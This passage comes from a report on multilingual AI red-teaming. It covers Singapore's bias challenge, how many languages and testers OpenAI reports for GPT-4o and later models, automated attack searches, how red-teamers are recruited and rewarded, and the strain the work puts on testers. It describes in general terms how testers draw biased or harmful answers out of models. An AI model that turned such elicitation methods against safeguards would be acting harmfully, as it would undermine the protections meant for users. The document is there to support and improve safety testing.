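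The criticism is fair about who controlled the test, but Canada, like Kenya, only translated and annotated for a test that Singapore ran. Japan and Australia did more, running the models themselves in Japanese and Mandarin. Since both models are open-weight and the prompts are public, Kenya could repeat the test without Singapore's permission if it had the staff and computing power. It would gain more from choosing the prompts, because the existing ones include questions about Japanese schools and celebrities but little about dangers particular to Kenya.

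### Languages listed and testers per language

AI companies sometimes report how many languages their testers speak. OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers on GPT-4o, which it released in 2024. Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. The GPT-4o system card, a safety document that accompanies a model's release, lists the fields in which testers said they had expertise, including "Languages and Linguistics", chemistry, law and child safety.

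The total of 45 languages doesn't show how thoroughly the red-teamers tested each one. A hundred people divided evenly among 45 languages would give about two per language, but the real division was probably uneven. One Amharic speaker would add Amharic to the total, even if that person tested the model only in English. The Singapore challenge covered far fewer languages, but we know that five people tested Thai and how long they had.

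The number of languages in a report can also come from a test that has little to do with harm. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives results in 14 languages for the safety classifier that the ALTO team later compared with its own. These results come from a professionally translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They show that the classifier can answer exam questions in those languages, but not that it can recognise a threat.

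For GPT-5, OpenAI tested harmful requests in multiple languages and used models to grade the answers. This is closer to what a user in Nairobi or Tehran would want to know. But the institutes found that the same grader can work well in one language and miss half the harm in another, so people need to check its grading in each language.

More recent testing relies heavily on automation. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human experts and external testers, and ran an automatic search for weaknesses that took more than 700,000 GPU hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a similar combination of internal and external human testers and models trained to attack other models. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra resists such attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

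Automated attackers could make it much cheaper to test models in languages with few human red-teamers. A company would still need people who know the language to check whether the attacks resemble what users write and whether the grader has assessed the answers correctly. They could examine a sample, so three people might be enough to supervise thousands of automated tests.

When IMDA checked in October 2024, Meta listed eight supported languages for Llama, AI Singapore listed 11 for SEA-LION, and Cohere listed 23 for Aya. Anthropic published no official list for Claude 3.5, although the model could reply in many languages. These lists help users judge whether a model will understand them, but they don't show who tested its safety in each language. To show that, a company would have to publish the number of testers and reviewers per language, the kinds of harm they covered and the hours they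 spent.

### Selection and reward

Singapore invited people through institutes, while a test in the United States that autumn was open to any adult resident. Humane Intelligence ran it with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers then chose red-teamers for a second, in-person test from the 30 highest scorers. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue that public recruitment gives access to the diversity of a whole country or region, and that most countries developing AI could adopt it. They helped run the exercises and do not report whether an open call finds more harms than an invited team.

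An open call can reach people no institute knows, such as a taxi driver who hears new slang every day. But it works best where many people speak the language, have internet access and hear about the test. For a small language, an institute or community group may have to look for testers one by one, and may find the same people repeatedly. At least two of Japan's six delegates to Singapore, Satoshi Sekine and Tasuku Sasaki, also contributed to the joint test, as did four of the IMDA staff who had checked English flags.

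Red-teamers in Singapore received points and prizes, and IMDA's report gives no fee or hourly rate for either round. They earned three points for getting a biased answer with one prompt, two points with two prompts, one with three and none with four or more. They also earned bonuses for covering several kinds of bias and for original prompts. China's team won, ahead of India's and South Korea's.

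These rules influenced what the red-teamers looked for. IMDA wanted short examples it could turn into a benchmark, so it gave people no reason to look for bias that appears only in a long conversation. Points for each accepted flag also encourage people to submit doubtful cases, which adds to the annotators' work. A fixed hourly fee would reduce that incentive, but it would also give people less reason to search hard.

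Prizes suit researchers who can take part as part of their jobs, but a freelance translator would have to give up paid work for a chance of winning. According to the University of Tokyo report, red-teamers at the event agreed that future challenges should invite students and volunteers, who would have more time for careful work in their local languages. Inviting them would enlarge the pool, but it could also make safety testing in these languages depend on people working for free.

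Singapore repeated the challenge in 2026 with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), the event kept its multilingual focus, and participants tested whether AI applications leaked data.

### The effects on red-teamers' health

The work in Singapore was fairly mild. Participants spent a few hours asking about stereotypes in the role of an ordinary user. Other red-teamers have to imagine being a harasser, a terrorist or a sex trafficker, plan what that person would ask, and then judge whether the answer would help that person. Some first have to study the groups they will imitate, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024).

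That paper found little empirical research on how this affects people. It cites one study in which red-teamers, content moderators and data labellers faced similar psychological difficulties. The comparison is plausible, given the trauma that doctors diagnosed in moderators in Nairobi, but the rates of illness may differ greatly. Moderators see videos of real victims, while red-teamers often work with invented text but have to write the threats themselves.

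*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red-teamers' unmet mental health needs are a workplace safety problem, and that the harm comes partly from having to act as an adversary. If so, some protections that can help moderators, such as blurring images, would not help someone who has to invent and send a cruel message. The paper proposes measures for individuals and employers, adapted from other jobs with similar psychological demands. Employers could test these measures by recording red-teamers' health before a project, giving the measures to half of them and comparing the two groups afterwards.

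People who test in their own language may face an additional strain, because the most useful insults to test are often aimed at their own community. A Tigrayan red-teamer would know which words to try because others had used them against Tigrayans. As with AfriHate's Hausa annotators, stopping is easier when someone else can take over. Singapore's teams had five red-teamers each, so one could have stopped without ending the test, but the joint test had only one reviewer for Telugu.
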